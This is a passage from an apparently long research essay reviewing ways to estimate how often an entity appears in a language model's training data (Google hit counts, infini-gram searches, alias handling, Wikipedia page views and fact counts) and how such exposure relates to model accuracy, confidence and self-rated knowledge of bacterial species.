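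Copied pages inflate the hit count without adding information. Van den Bosch and colleagues cite an older estimate that about a third of all web pages are duplicates and another 8% are spam. Search engines and many developers preparing training text remove some copies, but they use different methods. A species whose description appears on a hundred copied pages could have a hundred hits but only a few occurrences in the training text.

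If researchers judge language models by hit counts, the models' own output can become part of the standard. For example, someone could have a model write a page about every known bacterium, which would add a hit for each species. Those pages might contain only what the model had already learned, including its mistakes.

Pages newer than a model's training text can distort hit counts for familiar species as well as newly described ones. If a species caused a widely reported outbreak in 2024, its hit count would include thousands of pages that could not have been in the training text of the benchmark's older models. Newer models would then have an advantage unrelated to better self-knowledge.

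Finally, a search index and a model's training data contain different text. Some websites admit search engines but block the crawlers that collect training text. Developers also leave out pages they consider low quality, and they may add books and other documents that a web search does not find. Earlier studies cited by Thelwall and Wilkinson found that search engines covered American websites better than those of other countries. A bacterium studied mainly in China or Brazil could therefore have a low hit count even if a model had trained on plenty of text about it.

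Despite these problems, Jadair's small test with sports leagues suggests that hit counts have some relation to what models learn.

### Can researchers still collect hit counts in 2026?

In May 2024, Google moved its hit counts from the main results page to a menu called "Tools", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Number Of Search Results Dropped Google Search Results Page (Hidden Under Tools)* (2024). That November, Danny Sullivan, who handled Google's public communication about search, explained the decision. He called the counts "really broad estimates" that are "not necessarily a measure of interest or popularity", as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Explains Why Its Hiding Results Count In Search* (2024).

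Sullivan recommended Google Trends instead. It tracks how often people search for a term, so it would be a different reference signal, not a more accurate hit count.

Google has also tested removing the counts altogether. They were still under the Tools menu in May 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Tests Moving About Results Count Within Tools Menu* (2025), and Jadair's 2026 post uses them, so at least some people could still see them recently.

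Checking the counts now takes more work. In September 2025, Search Engine Journal reported that a setting for showing 100 results per page had stopped working, so it takes more clicks to reach the end of a list. In 2026, Pew Research Center reported that Google would sometimes show an interactive AI interface instead of a list of links.

Google's main service for collecting hit counts automatically is the *Custom Search JSON API*. Its documentation states that the service no longer accepts new customers and will close on 1 January 2027. Until then, existing customers get 100 free searches a day and can buy more at $5 per thousand, up to 10,000 a day.

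At those rates, searching for all 3,884 species would take 39 days for free, or one day for less than $20. The paid option is much better for a ranking because the free one would take almost as long as the six weeks in which Google's counts once rose 23-fold.

From 2027, developers who want to search the whole web will have to apply for a separate service, according to Google's *Evolving Programmable Search Engine*. Google already limits new free search engines to at most 50 websites. heise online's *Google is discontinuing its free web search index for developers* reports that this service has no public prices.

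Bing is no longer an alternative. Its API stopped returning hit counts in 2012, as the University of Wolverhampton's *Link Analysis and Searching with Webometric Analyst via the Bing API* explains. Microsoft scheduled the API's complete shutdown for 11 August 2025 and directed customers to a service that supplies web content to AI agents.

Google prohibits programs from collecting results through its ordinary website. Unless the new service provides hit counts, anyone repeating the benchmark in 2027 will have to read them off the screen, if Google still shows them. At 20 seconds per species, this would take about 22 hours.

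## How often does an entity appear in the training data, and do models reflect it?

Hit counts are at best an indirect estimate of how much text about an entity a model trained on. For a few models, such as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, the training data is public, so researchers can measure an entity's pretraining exposure by counting its mentions in that data. Unlike a Google estimate, this count is the same every time if researchers use the same data, aliases and matching rules, but those choices can change the count a great deal.

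### Finding a name in trillions of tokens

Reading through trillions of tokens for every name would take far too long. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, describe a search tool that avoids this with a suffix array. This is a list of every starting position in the text, sorted alphabetically by what follows. For the toy text "aabaca", the list is:

| Row | Starting position | Text from there on |
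|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | a |
| 2 | 1 | aabaca |
| 3 | 2 | abaca |
| 4 | 4 | aca |
| 5 | 3 | baca |
| 6 | 5 | ca |

Because the list is sorted, all occurrences of a string are in neighbouring rows. The string "a" has rows 1 to 4, so it occurs four times, and "ab" has only row 3. The program therefore needs to find only the first and last matching rows. To find each one, it checks the middle row to determine which half of the list contains the row it is looking for, then repeats this with that half. In a list of 58 billion positions, finding each row takes about 36 steps.

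Infini-gram applies the method to tokens instead of letters. It can split a large collection into parts, search them at the same time and add up the counts. Counting a string in a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens took less than 20 milliseconds on average.

A token-based search finds a name only where the text splits into the same tokens. *API Endpoint*, the documentation for infini-gram, gives a count of 2,349,754 for "University of Washington" in the open dataset RedPajama. The first token in that search includes the space before "University", so the count probably misses the name where it comes straight after an opening bracket. This could matter for bacteria, since authors often put species names in brackets.

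### Which names belong to an entity?

Counting only one of an entity's names misses text that uses the others. Researchers usually get the other names from Wikidata, a free database that gives each entity an identifier and a list of aliases. Some of these aliases are too ambiguous to use, such as "us" for the United States. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) uses GPT-4.1 to check each alias and keep only those that refer to a single entity.

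Adding the counts for overlapping names can count the same mention twice. For example, every occurrence of "United States of America" also contains "United States". Searching for either name and counting each place in the text once avoids this. Infini-gram accepts searches that join names with OR, and Mozafari and colleagues report that it handles the overlaps.

Removing ambiguous aliases can also remove most of an entity's mentions. "*E. coli*" nearly always means *Escherichia coli*, but it can also mean *Entamoeba coli*, an amoeba that lives in the human gut. A strict filter would delete the alias and lose a huge number of mentions of the bacterium. Keeping the alias would barely distort the bacterium's count but would greatly inflate the amoeba's.

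Biologists have built tools for this problem. *The SPECIES and ORGANISMS Resources for Fast and Accurate Identification* describes a dictionary that includes abbreviated names such as *C. sativa* for *Cannabis sativa*. The abbreviations catch more mentions but produce more false matches. The tool *LINNAEUS* uses a set of rules to resolve ambiguous names. If the rules fail, it gives each candidate species a probability based on how often authors mention it. An unclear "*E. coli*" might then add 0.99 to the bacterium's count and 0.01 to the amoeba's.

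### Counting mentions of Buffalo

"Buffalo" can mean a city in New York State, an American football team (the Buffalo Bills) or an animal. *LMEnt* uses a passage from the Wikipedia article on Josh Allen, who plays for the team, to compare string matching with entity linking. The table shows whether each method would count four of the passage's mentions towards the team's total:

| Mention in the passage | Search for "Buffalo Bills" | Search for "Buffalo Bills" or "Buffalo" | Entity linking |
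|---|---|---|---|
| "the Buffalo Bills" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "his Buffalo tenure" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "the team" | No | No | Yes |
| "based in Buffalo, New York" | No | Yes (wrongly) | No |
| Total for the team | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Adding the alias gives the right total for these four mentions, but only because one error cancels out another.

An entity linker is a program that compares the words around a name with a description of each candidate entity and chooses the best match. For the last mention in the table, it chose the city with a score of 0.98. Another program groups expressions that refer to the same thing, so it grouped "the team" and "his Buffalo tenure" with "the Buffalo Bills".

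*LMEnt* also compared the methods on 1,000 entities, using a language model to judge whether each retrieved passage was about the entity. Precision, the share of passages judged to be about the entity, stayed above 97% for entity linking regardless of how many passages it retrieved. It fell to 84% for exact searches for the standard name, and to 27% for searches that added every Wikidata alias and ignored capitalization. Filtering the aliases, as Mozafari and colleagues did, should avoid many of these errors.

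Entity linking is much slower than string matching. Linking the entities in English Wikipedia's 3.6 billion tokens took five days on eight powerful graphics processors. At that speed, the 7.4 trillion tokens that Mozafari and colleagues searched would take the same processors about 28 years. The method also benefited from Wikipedia's links between articles, which most other text lacks.

Even a perfect count of all an entity's names may not reflect what a model can state about it when a question uses only one of them. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models the same questions using different names for the same entity. Pythia-12B, an older open model, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Changes in spelling or punctuation made less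 difference than aliases and abbreviations.

Nishida and colleagues then tested which count was more closely related to accuracy. For questions with the standard name, Pythia-12B's accuracy had a partial correlation of 0.15 with the total count over all names, after adjusting for the count of the standard name. The count of the standard name added nothing after adjusting for the total (−0.01). For questions with alternative names, both counts had small partial correlations with accuracy (0.15 and 0.06). It is therefore sensible to add up the counts for all names when the question uses the standard one. But for a species that biologists have renamed, a model might do worse on questions that use the new name than the total count suggests.

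### How exposure compares with page views and popularity judgements

Mozafari and colleagues used infini-gram to index the published training data of OLMo-3-7B and OLMo-3.1-32B. They drew 5,000 random entities from Wikidata for each of five types: people, locations, organisations, works of art and products. They counted how often each entity's names occurred in the training data, then kept the 200 entities of each type with the fewest occurrences and the 200 with the most, 2,000 in total.

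They compared exposure with three other signals:

- Page views were the total for the entity's Wikipedia article from July 2015 to December 2024.
- For direct judgements, the model rated the entity's popularity from 0 to 1000. Each score was the average of three attempts.
- For pairwise judgements, the model chose the more popular of two entities and briefly justified its choice. The majority of three attempts decided each pair.

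They turned the pairwise choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each entity $i$ a strength $s_i$ such that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

An entity with a strength of 3 should beat one with a strength of 1 in 75% of comparisons. The method finds the strengths that best fit all the choices.

The table gives Spearman's rho between each signal and exposure, averaged over the five types:

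| Signal | All 400 entities per type | 200 least exposed | 200 most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| 7B model, direct | 0.614 | 0.235 | 0.302 |
| 7B model, pairwise | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
| 32B model, direct | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
| 32B model, pairwise | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |

Across all 400 entities per type, the correlations for page views and for the 32B model's judgements were highest for locations and lowest for products. For example, the correlation for the 32B model's pairwise judgements was 0.857 for locations and 0.722 for products. The 7B model's correlations were highest for people.

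Pairwise judgements did better than direct ones on average, sometimes by a lot. Among the 200 most exposed people, the 32B model's rho was only 0.126 for direct scores but 0.602 for pairwise judgements. One possible reason is that the model gave many famous people the same few scores, whereas a pairwise question forces a choice. If so, asking which of two species a model knows more about might also make a benchmark of self-rated knowledge more informative.

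Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgements follow exposure more closely than they follow Wikipedia popularity. Testing this requires the correlation between the judgements and page views, but their table reports only correlations with exposure. If exposure correlates at 0.755 with page views and at 0.795 with the 32B model's judgements, the missing correlation could be anywhere from about 0.20 to almost 1. The models' judgements might therefore follow page views at least as closely as they follow exposure.

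### What happens when the middle is missing

Mozafari and colleagues kept only the extremes, leaving out 4,600 of the 5,000 entities of each type. They did this to limit the number of prompts, since comparing every pair would have taken about 750 million instead of 4.8 million. A random sample of 400 per type would have required the same number of prompts and given a better estimate of the correlation across the whole range.

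To see how much the choice matters, imagine a signal that puts all 200 highly exposed entities above all 200 obscure ones, but orders each group at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average ranks of the two groups are 0.25 and 0.75. The variance between the groups is therefore 1/16, compared with 1/12 for all the ranks, and

$$\rho = \frac{1/16}{1/12} = 0.75$$

A signal that only separates famous entities from obscure ones would get almost the same rho as page views did (0.755). Page views contain some information about the order within each group, but they also put some entities in the wrong group.

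Without the selection, the correlation might be only about 0.50. If exposure and page views, on suitable scales, had a joint normal distribution with that rho across all 5,000 entities, keeping only the top and bottom 4% would raise rho to about 0.75, while rho within each group would be only about 0.2. The reported values are close to these, at 0.755 overall and 0.101 and 0.408 within the groups. The real distribution may be different, but the reported overall correlation is compatible with a much weaker relationship across ordinary entities.

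The correlations within the groups are low partly because each group spans a narrow range. Mozafari and colleagues suggest that page views become unreliable for obscure entities. They might be right, but page views would correlate poorly with exposure in such a narrow group even if they were as reliable as elsewhere. Errors in the counts may also lower the correlations, because a few false matches can move a rarely mentioned entity past many others.

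Comparing signals within the same group is fairer. Among the least exposed entities, the 32B model's pairwise judgements reached 0.308, while page views reached 0.101. With 200 entities of each of five types, the standard error of each average is about 0.03, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

But ambiguous names could explain some of it. Mozafari and colleagues describe a check on aliases, but not on the entities' main names. If an obscure footballer shares a name with hundreds of other people, the exposure count will be too high. The model may also judge the footballer to be popular because the name appears often in its training data, while the page views stay low. This would raise the correlation between exposure and the model's judgements without raising the correlation between page views and those judgements. Picking the 200 entities with the highest counts also makes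 the sample more likely to include inflated counts.

### From popularity to knowledge

The prompts told the models to act as a "popularity estimator" and never asked how much they knew. A model could correctly judge a band to be popular while knowing almost nothing about its members. The study is therefore closer to Template 3 of the bacterial benchmark, which asks about the amount of published research, than to a test of self-knowledge. A simple extension would be to ask the same OLMo models to rate their own knowledge of the same 2,000 entities.

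The correlations also can't show that exposure causes the judgements. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, tested this by changing the training text. One of their tasks was to say which of two countries is larger. Brazil has about 15 times the area of France, but the training text in their example mentions France 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million times.

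Early in training, the models tended to choose whichever country the text had mentioned more often. They then chose by the order of the names in the question, before learning to compare the areas once they had seen enough examples of the task. When Chan and colleagues trained small models on text that mentioned the countries about equally often, the early preference became much weaker. The frequency of a name can therefore influence a model's answer to a question that isn't about frequency.

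The influence faded as the small models trained, but even late in training they were more accurate when the right answer was also the more frequent name. Larger OLMo 2 models, trained only on ordinary text, went through the phases in the same order, although some phases were missing for some tasks. Frequency might also lead a model to overrate its knowledge of names that are common in its training text, but neither study tested this.

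### Page views when the training data is secret

Most companies do not publish their training data, so researchers often use Wikipedia page views to estimate how often an entity appears in it. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) tested whether an entity's popularity, measured by monthly page views, could predict which facts a model had memorised. They used PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions that they generated from Wikidata. Counting mentions would have required either a huge amount of entity linking or noisy string searches, and the training data of GPT-3, one of the models they tested, was not public. Page views were free and easy to download.

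The correlation between the logarithm of page views and correct answers was about 0.4 for the strongest version of GPT-3 in the study and about 0.1 for GPT-Neo-1.3B, a much smaller model. These models are now old, and the correlations use individual right and wrong answers, which are noisier than an average over many questions about an entity. Page views also predicted accuracy better for some kinds of facts than for others. They predicted little for questions about which country something is in, apparently because models could often guess the answer from the name.

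*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compared page views with the probability that each of 22 models gave to an entity's name. The average correlation (rho) was 0.70, ranging from 0.51 to 0.85. This suggests that page views reflect what is familiar to many models, including some whose training data is secret. But a name made of common words can have a high probability even if few people have heard of the entity, so name probability is an imperfect measure of exposure.

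Page views measure how much people read about an entity, while exposure measures how much they write about it. The two can differ for several reasons:

- **Language.** Each language edition of Wikipedia has its own page views. A small Polish town may have many readers in Polish and hardly any in English, so English page views would underestimate its exposure in a model trained on both languages.
- **News.** When a famous person dies, millions of people may read the article within days. The amount of text about the person grows too, but probably by a much smaller proportion.
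- **Date.** The page view data starts in July 2015, but training text includes older pages. An event that people discussed mainly in 2005 could have few page views for its exposure. Views from after the training data ends are also misleading. Mozafari and colleagues excluded them for this reason, and give Greenland as an example of an entity whose popularity may have risen since.

An entity without a Wikipedia article has no page views, even if it appears often in other text. Nishida and colleagues also warn that Wikipedia and Wikidata cover some places and groups of people better than others. Page views are therefore likely to be least useful for the obscure bacteria that specialists most need help with.

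### What a raw count leaves out

Two entities mentioned equally often in a collection of text can have very different exposure during training, because developers remove some documents, repeat others and train in several stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the models that Mozafari and colleagues tested, illustrates how much these choices can matter.

Removing duplicates cut the number of web documents from 38.7 billion to 9.7 billion. A count made before this step would overstate a model's exposure to any entity described on many copied pages.

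The developers then chose how much of each kind of text to use. They repeated the best web pages up to seven times and left out many of the worst. Academic documents made up about 10% of the available tokens but 14% of the final mixture, which should increase the model's exposure to bacteria that appear mainly in scientific papers. A count over the available text would miss these changes. Mozafari and colleagues indexed the final mixture, so their counts should include most of the repetition.

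Even the final mixture doesn't exactly match what each model trained on. The 32B model's main training run stopped after 5.5 trillion of the 5.93 trillion tokens, so it skipped about 7% of the text. A shorter stage called midtraining then used text that the developers had selected or generated to improve particular skills. That text included 3 billion tokens of questions and answers that another model wrote from Wikipedia passages, so entities with Wikipedia articles got extra exposure.

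According to *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), the developers of the 32B model did two separate midtraining runs on different sets of 100 billion tokens, then merged the resulting models. Mozafari and colleagues list only one midtraining dataset of that size, so their counts may miss some of the text. They also tested versions of the models further trained to follow instructions, and their index did not cover that training data.

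The timing of a mention matters too. In *Hubble* (2025), researchers inserted passages at different points in training, and the models could forget a passage that did not appear again later. Models trained on less data were also better at memorising a password that appeared only once. These experiments tested whether models memorised particular passages, so the effects on general knowledge of an entity may be different. Still, they suggest that a hundred mentions in 100 billion tokens may have more effect than a hundred mentions in 500 billion.

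When a model's training data is secret, outsiders can only estimate how often an entity appears in it. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) shows that measurements of a model's internal activity can predict how often a term occurred in its training data. The method was developed on one model and also worked well on another with different training data. But it requires access to the model's internal activity, which companies do not provide for models like GPT-4.

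An easier option is to count names in a public collection and assume that the model's secret training data is similar. Infini-gram's free online service searches several public collections, the largest of which contain about 4.6 trillion tokens. At one search per second, counting the 3,884 species in the bacterial benchmark would take just over an hour. Anyone could repeat the searches and get the same numbers, which is an advantage over Google hit counts.

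Mallen and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether frequencies in public collections match those in private ones. For gpt-4, the new counts would therefore still be a substitute for exposure. Münch and colleagues could check how good a substitute they are by also giving their prompt to an OLMo model and comparing its ratings with hit counts, page views and the model's actual exposure to each species.

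## Is it enough to count the entity, or must facts be counted?

Suppose that a thousand web pages list species A among hundreds of other bacteria, but only one paper gives its cell shape. Only five papers mention species B, and each of them gives its cell shape:

| | Species A | Species B |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that name the species | 1,001 | 5 |
| Documents that give its cell shape | 1 | 5 |

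Species A's name appears 200 times as often as species B's. A model trained on this text might recognise A's name more readily, but it had only one chance to learn A's shape, compared with five for B's. Predicting what a model knows about a species may therefore require counting statements of facts.

### Documents that contain both the question and the answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that support the answer to a trivia question. For "Where was Dante born?", these were the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when ten documents supported the answer and more than 55% when 10,000 did.

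Counting documents that mention only the question's entity, or only the answer's, worked less well. These counts correlated with accuracy overall, but not among questions whose two entities appeared together fewer than five times. A question about the cell shape of species A would fall in this group. *LMEnt* also found that the number of passages mentioning both entities correlated more strongly with its largest model's accuracy than the count for either entity alone, or the page views of either.

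Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether the documents cause the model's knowledge. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents that supported a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had many such documents in the first run. However, the deleted documents made up about 30% of the training text and contained many other mentions of the same entities, so the experiment can't separate the effect of stating a fact from the effect of naming the entity. Deleting only the sentences that state the fact would be a cleaner test.

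Two names can also appear in one document without the fact that connects them. Kandpal and colleagues read 300 of their supporting documents and found that only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, while another 27% contained something relevant. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) searched the training text of nanochat, a family of small open models, for the answers to 3,610 questions that people had typed into Google, then had a language model check each match. The answer appeared in at least one retrieved document for 73.9% of the questions, but only 66.2% of the questions had a match that passed the check. For a question whose listed answer was Rihanna, one false match was a sentence about Icelandic musicians.

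By these verified counts, the models with about two billion parameters were more than twice as accurate when the answer was found in more than 50 documents as when it was found in one to five. The models with 561 million parameters got about 1% of the questions right and showed no such increase.

Kandpal and colleagues also compared their counts of supporting documents across five public text collections and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. A public collection may therefore rank facts in roughly the same order as a model's secret training data would. But most of the trivia facts had between 100 and 100,000 supporting documents, and the agreement could be much weaker for facts about obscure bacteria.

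### How much does a model learn from each statement?

Sample efficiency is how well a model learns from a given number of examples. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) compares it across eight models trained on the same five billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The models cover four designs in two sizes each, ranging from 172 to 432 million parameters.

The search counted a fact each time its subject and object appeared in the same sentence. A sentence that mentions both the Boeing 747 and Boeing, for example, counts as a statement of who makes the aircraft. The search allowed for aliases, capital letters and different word endings, but didn't check whether the sentence stated the fact. It also missed facts spread over two sentences. That would be a serious problem for bacteria, because descriptions often name the species in one sentence and continue "Cells are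 rod-shaped" in the next.

For each fact, the models chose among several statements, such as "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" and the same sentence with other cities. Christoph and colleagues then grouped the facts by frequency and computed two measures of sample efficiency.

The first is a weighted average of the accuracy in each bucket. A bucket whose lowest frequency is $l_i$ has the weight

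$$w_i = e^{-0.05\,l_i}$$

A bucket that starts at 64 statements therefore has about 4% of the weight of one that starts at a single statement. Facts with no counted statements have no weight.

The second measure comes from a curve for the probability that a model gets a fact right after $x$ statements:

$$F(x) = 1 - \left(L_0 + \frac{x_0}{(1+x)^{\alpha}}\right)$$

Here $L_0$ is the error that remains however often the text states a fact, and $x_0$ sets the error at zero statements. All the models share these two values, which came out at 0 and 0.88. Each model has its own $\alpha$, and a higher $\alpha$ means the model learns more from each statement.

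| Model | Parameters | Accuracy, under 1,024 statements | Accuracy, 1,024 or more | Weighted accuracy | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 209M | 26.2% | 83.4% | 21.8% | 0.084 |
| Llama | 208M | 29.1% | 88.7% | 24.1% | 0.103 |
| xLSTM | 247M | 26.4% | 79.4% | 21.7% | 0.086 |
| Mamba2 | 172M | 26.8% | 82.2% | 22.9% | 0.087 |
| GPT2 | 355M | 28.6% | 87.5% | 24.0% | 0.098 |
| Llama | 360M | 32.7% | 85.4% | 27.9% | 0.120 |
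| xLSTM | 406M | 29.0% | 82.2% | 24.2% | 0.100 |
| Mamba2 | 432M | 30.5% | 81.4% | 26.2% | 0.106 |

The larger version of each design always did better on the rarer facts, but the larger Llama and Mamba2 models did slightly worse than the smaller ones on the most frequent facts. The models differ more on frequent facts (9.3 percentage points) than on rare ones (6.5), although Christoph and colleagues conclude that models perform similarly on frequent facts and differ notably on rare ones. The differences on frequent facts don't follow model size, and some may be due to chance, since the overall accuracies imply that only about 3% of the facts were this frequent.

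In *LMEnt*, by contrast, larger models learned more of the facts that appeared in at least 100 passages, but hardly any more of the rarer ones. The type of test may explain the difference. Christoph and colleagues let the models choose from a list, where a slight preference for the right answer is enough, while the models in *LMEnt* had to produce the answer.

According to the curve, the larger Llama model has a 19% chance of knowing a fact stated once and a 29% chance of knowing one stated five times. If these figures applied to bacteria, they would be its chances of knowing the cell shapes of species A and B, respectively. Counting A's 1,001 mentions instead of the one statement of its cell shape would wrongly give 62%.

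The curve fits frequent facts poorly. It predicts 62% accuracy for the larger Llama model at 1,024 statements and 71% at 10,000, but the model got 85.4% of the facts in this range right. $\alpha$ therefore mostly measures how well a model learns rare facts. It has the advantage of depending little on which facts one tests. When Christoph and colleagues compared a set of mostly rare facts with a set of mostly common ones, $\alpha$ changed less than either accuracy or weighted accuracy.

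### Popularity, accuracy and confidence

In *How Knowledge Popularity Influences and Enhances LLM Knowledge Boundary Perception*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) compared fact counts with the models' confidence as well as their accuracy. They asked Llama3-8B, Qwen2-7B and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the answer.

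They measured the popularity of the entities in the question and the answer by the number of language editions of Wikipedia that cover them. Relation popularity was the number of Wikipedia documents that mention both entities. The table gives Spearman's rho with accuracy and confidence, averaged over the three models:

| | Accuracy: question | Accuracy: answer | Accuracy: relation | Confidence: question | Confidence: answer | Confidence: relation |
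|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.295 | 0.196 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.323 | 0.432 |
| Songs | 0.270 | 0.228 | 0.486 | 0.306 | 0.235 | 0.409 |
| Basketball | 0.140 | 0.285 | 0.245 | 0.225 | 0.064 | 0.111 |

Relation popularity was the best predictor of both accuracy and confidence for films and songs. Basketball was different, probably because two of the models knew few of the players and often guessed a well-known city. Such a guess is more likely to be right if the player comes from a popular city.

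In seven of the nine combinations of model and topic, question popularity correlated more strongly with confidence than with accuracy. Ni and colleagues suggest that a familiar name in the question can make a model confident even when it doesn't know the answer. But each answer is either right or wrong, so many answers tie on accuracy, and this limits how strongly accuracy can correlate with popularity. For ChatGPT on films, where 94.8% of answers were right, the formula derived earlier for rating levels gives a maximum correlation of only 0.39. After a rough correction that divides each accuracy correlation by its maximum, confidence has the stronger correlation in only four of the nine cases, so the evidence for Ni and colleagues' explanation is weak.

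The models were also most overconfident about obscure entities. Llama3 averaged 60% confidence on the basketball questions but got 13% right. As question popularity rose, accuracy rose faster than confidence, so the gap narrowed.

When the models were wrong, they tended to name an entity that was more popular than the right answer but appeared less often with the entity in the question. For example, Llama3 named Coline Serreau as the director of *Itinéraire d'un enfant gâté* with 95% confidence, but the director was Claude Lelouch. Only one Wikipedia document mentioned both Serreau and the film, compared with an average of 15 for films.

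This suggests a way to catch confident mistakes without knowing the right answer, by counting documents that mention both the question's entity and the model's answer. Ni and colleagues used several signals to predict whether an answer was right:

| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 78.4% |
| Relation popularity of the model's answer | 79.9% |
| Confidence and the model's own familiarity ratings | 80.3% |
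| Confidence and all three popularity counts | 83.7% |

The models rated from 1 to 10 how well they knew the film, the director and the relationship between the two. These familiarity ratings added a little information to the models' confidence, and the counts added considerably more. But counts can also mislead. Llama3 correctly named Rob Epstein as a director of *The Celluloid Closet* with 99% confidence, and the combined method rejected the answer because no document in the count mentioned both him and the film.

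### How easily does a false statement change the answer?

A model that has learned a fact well might be harder to mislead. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, tested this by putting statements such as "The capital of Slovenia is Oz" before a question. They defined a model's susceptibility for a question about an entity as

$$\chi = H(A) - H(A \mid C)$$

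$H(A)$ is the entropy of the model's answers over all the statements, and $H(A \mid C)$ is the average entropy when we know which statement came first. If the statements never change the model's answer probabilities, $\chi$ is zero.

Du and colleagues then counted how often an entity and its answer appeared within 50 words of each other in the Pile, the public text collection on which the Pythia models trained. For a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, the correlation (rho) between this count and susceptibility was −0.23. The correlation is weak partly because some rare pairs had high susceptibility and others had low, while frequent pairs mostly had low susceptibility. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their counts are noisy.

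Later work confirms the pattern for some models but not others. In *LMEnt*, false statements changed the model's answer most often when the training text rarely mentioned the entity and the true answer together. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models on the capitals of 218 countries. In 17 of them, the model was more likely to give the true capital despite a false statement if the country's name was common. The relationship disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

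Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on so much text may store even rare facts firmly, or that the frequencies they used don't match the models' training data. They used the general frequency of each country's name rather than counting facts. Even an obscure country has a well-documented capital, so their test can't show what happens with obscure bacteria.

Resistance to false statements would be an unreliable reference signal in any case. Rewording the question changed how often Qwen3-14B kept to the true capital by up to 95 percentage points.

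### Can an exposure threshold be defended?

A convenient version of the learnable knowledge standard would be a rule that a model ought to know any fact its training text states at least, say, 100 times. The main difficulty is that the right number depends heavily on the model.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, had models list academic references on 24 topics and scored the results from 0 to 1. For 16 models, the score was approximately

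$$q = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A score of 0.5 requires $\log_{10} S = (5.19 - 1.48\log_{10} P)/0.46$, where $P$ is the number of parameters in billions and $S$ is the number of papers on the topic, a stand-in for its frequency in the training data. This is about 220,000 papers for a model with 70 billion parameters and about 780 for one with 405 billion. These figures are rough because the formula explains 60% of the variance and $S$ counts papers on a topic instead of statements of a fact.

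In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) directly controlled how often facts appeared by mixing invented biographies into web text. A model with ten times as many parameters could learn facts that were about 14 times as rare.

Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity, and training uses it first for whatever most improves the prediction of the text. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates this capacity at two bits of knowledge per parameter. If there are eight possible cell shapes, storing one takes at most three bits. Storing the shapes of all 3,884 species in the bacterial benchmark would then take only about 6,000 parameters, not counting what the model needs to recognise the names. Even a small model has room for these shapes, but they compete for capacity with everything else in the text.

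This competition means that even for one model, the number of times a fact is stated is not enough to tell whether the model will learn it. When biographies made up 20% of the training text, a model with 70 million parameters memorised almost none of them, even after each had appeared about 3,000 times. When they made up 40%, the same model was already learning them after each had appeared about 400 times. A threshold should therefore take into account a fact's share of the training text as well as the number of times it appears.

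Even the share is not enough if the models have different designs. According to the curves of Christoph and colleagues, the larger Llama model needs about 110 statements of a fact to have a 50% chance of getting it right. The larger GPT2 model needs about 320, although the two models are almost the same size and were trained on the same text.

The threshold also depends on the fact. A model can infer some facts that its training text never states, such as a trait shared by a whole genus. The curve of Christoph and colleagues gives a 12% chance of a correct answer even when no statements of the fact were counted, which may reflect such inferences as well as lucky guesses and statements the count missed. Li (2026) tries to avoid inference in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* by asking about facts such as the year an institution was founded. For bacteria, exact genome length would be a better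 test of exposure than cell shape.

Wording matters too. *Facts in Stats* describes experiments in which models could answer questions about a fact only if the training text had expressed it in several different ways. A model may therefore learn less from a hundred copies of one database page than from five papers that each describe the species in different words. A fixed format can still help when added to ordinary prose. Gu, Lyu and colleagues trained a model on real biographies that they had already paraphrased ten times. Adding short records with only a name, birth date and occupation greatly increased the number of facts the model learned, even though the total share of biographical text stayed the same.

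A single threshold for all models and facts is therefore hard to defend. It would be better to use verified statements in a model's training text to estimate a learning curve for each kind of fact, which would predict the model's chance of answering correctly. Averaging these chances over a species' traits would give the model's expected accuracy for that species. With an open model such as OLMo, researchers could compare this expected accuracy with the model's actual accuracy and its self-ratings. If actual accuracy is much lower than the curve predicts, something may have gone wrong in training, but an accurate self-rating should still be low.

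## Do publication and citation counts measure what is known about an entity?

Counting statements of facts requires a model's training text, which most developers keep private. The scientific literature is much easier to search, because bibliographic databases list millions of papers with their titles, abstracts and dates. These databases supply two of the candidate reference signals, publication counts and citation counts. Publication counts are closer to the amount of recorded evidence, while citation counts mostly measure influence.

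In this invented example, the two counts point in opposite directions:

| | Soil bacterium | Hot-spring bacterium |
|---|---|---|
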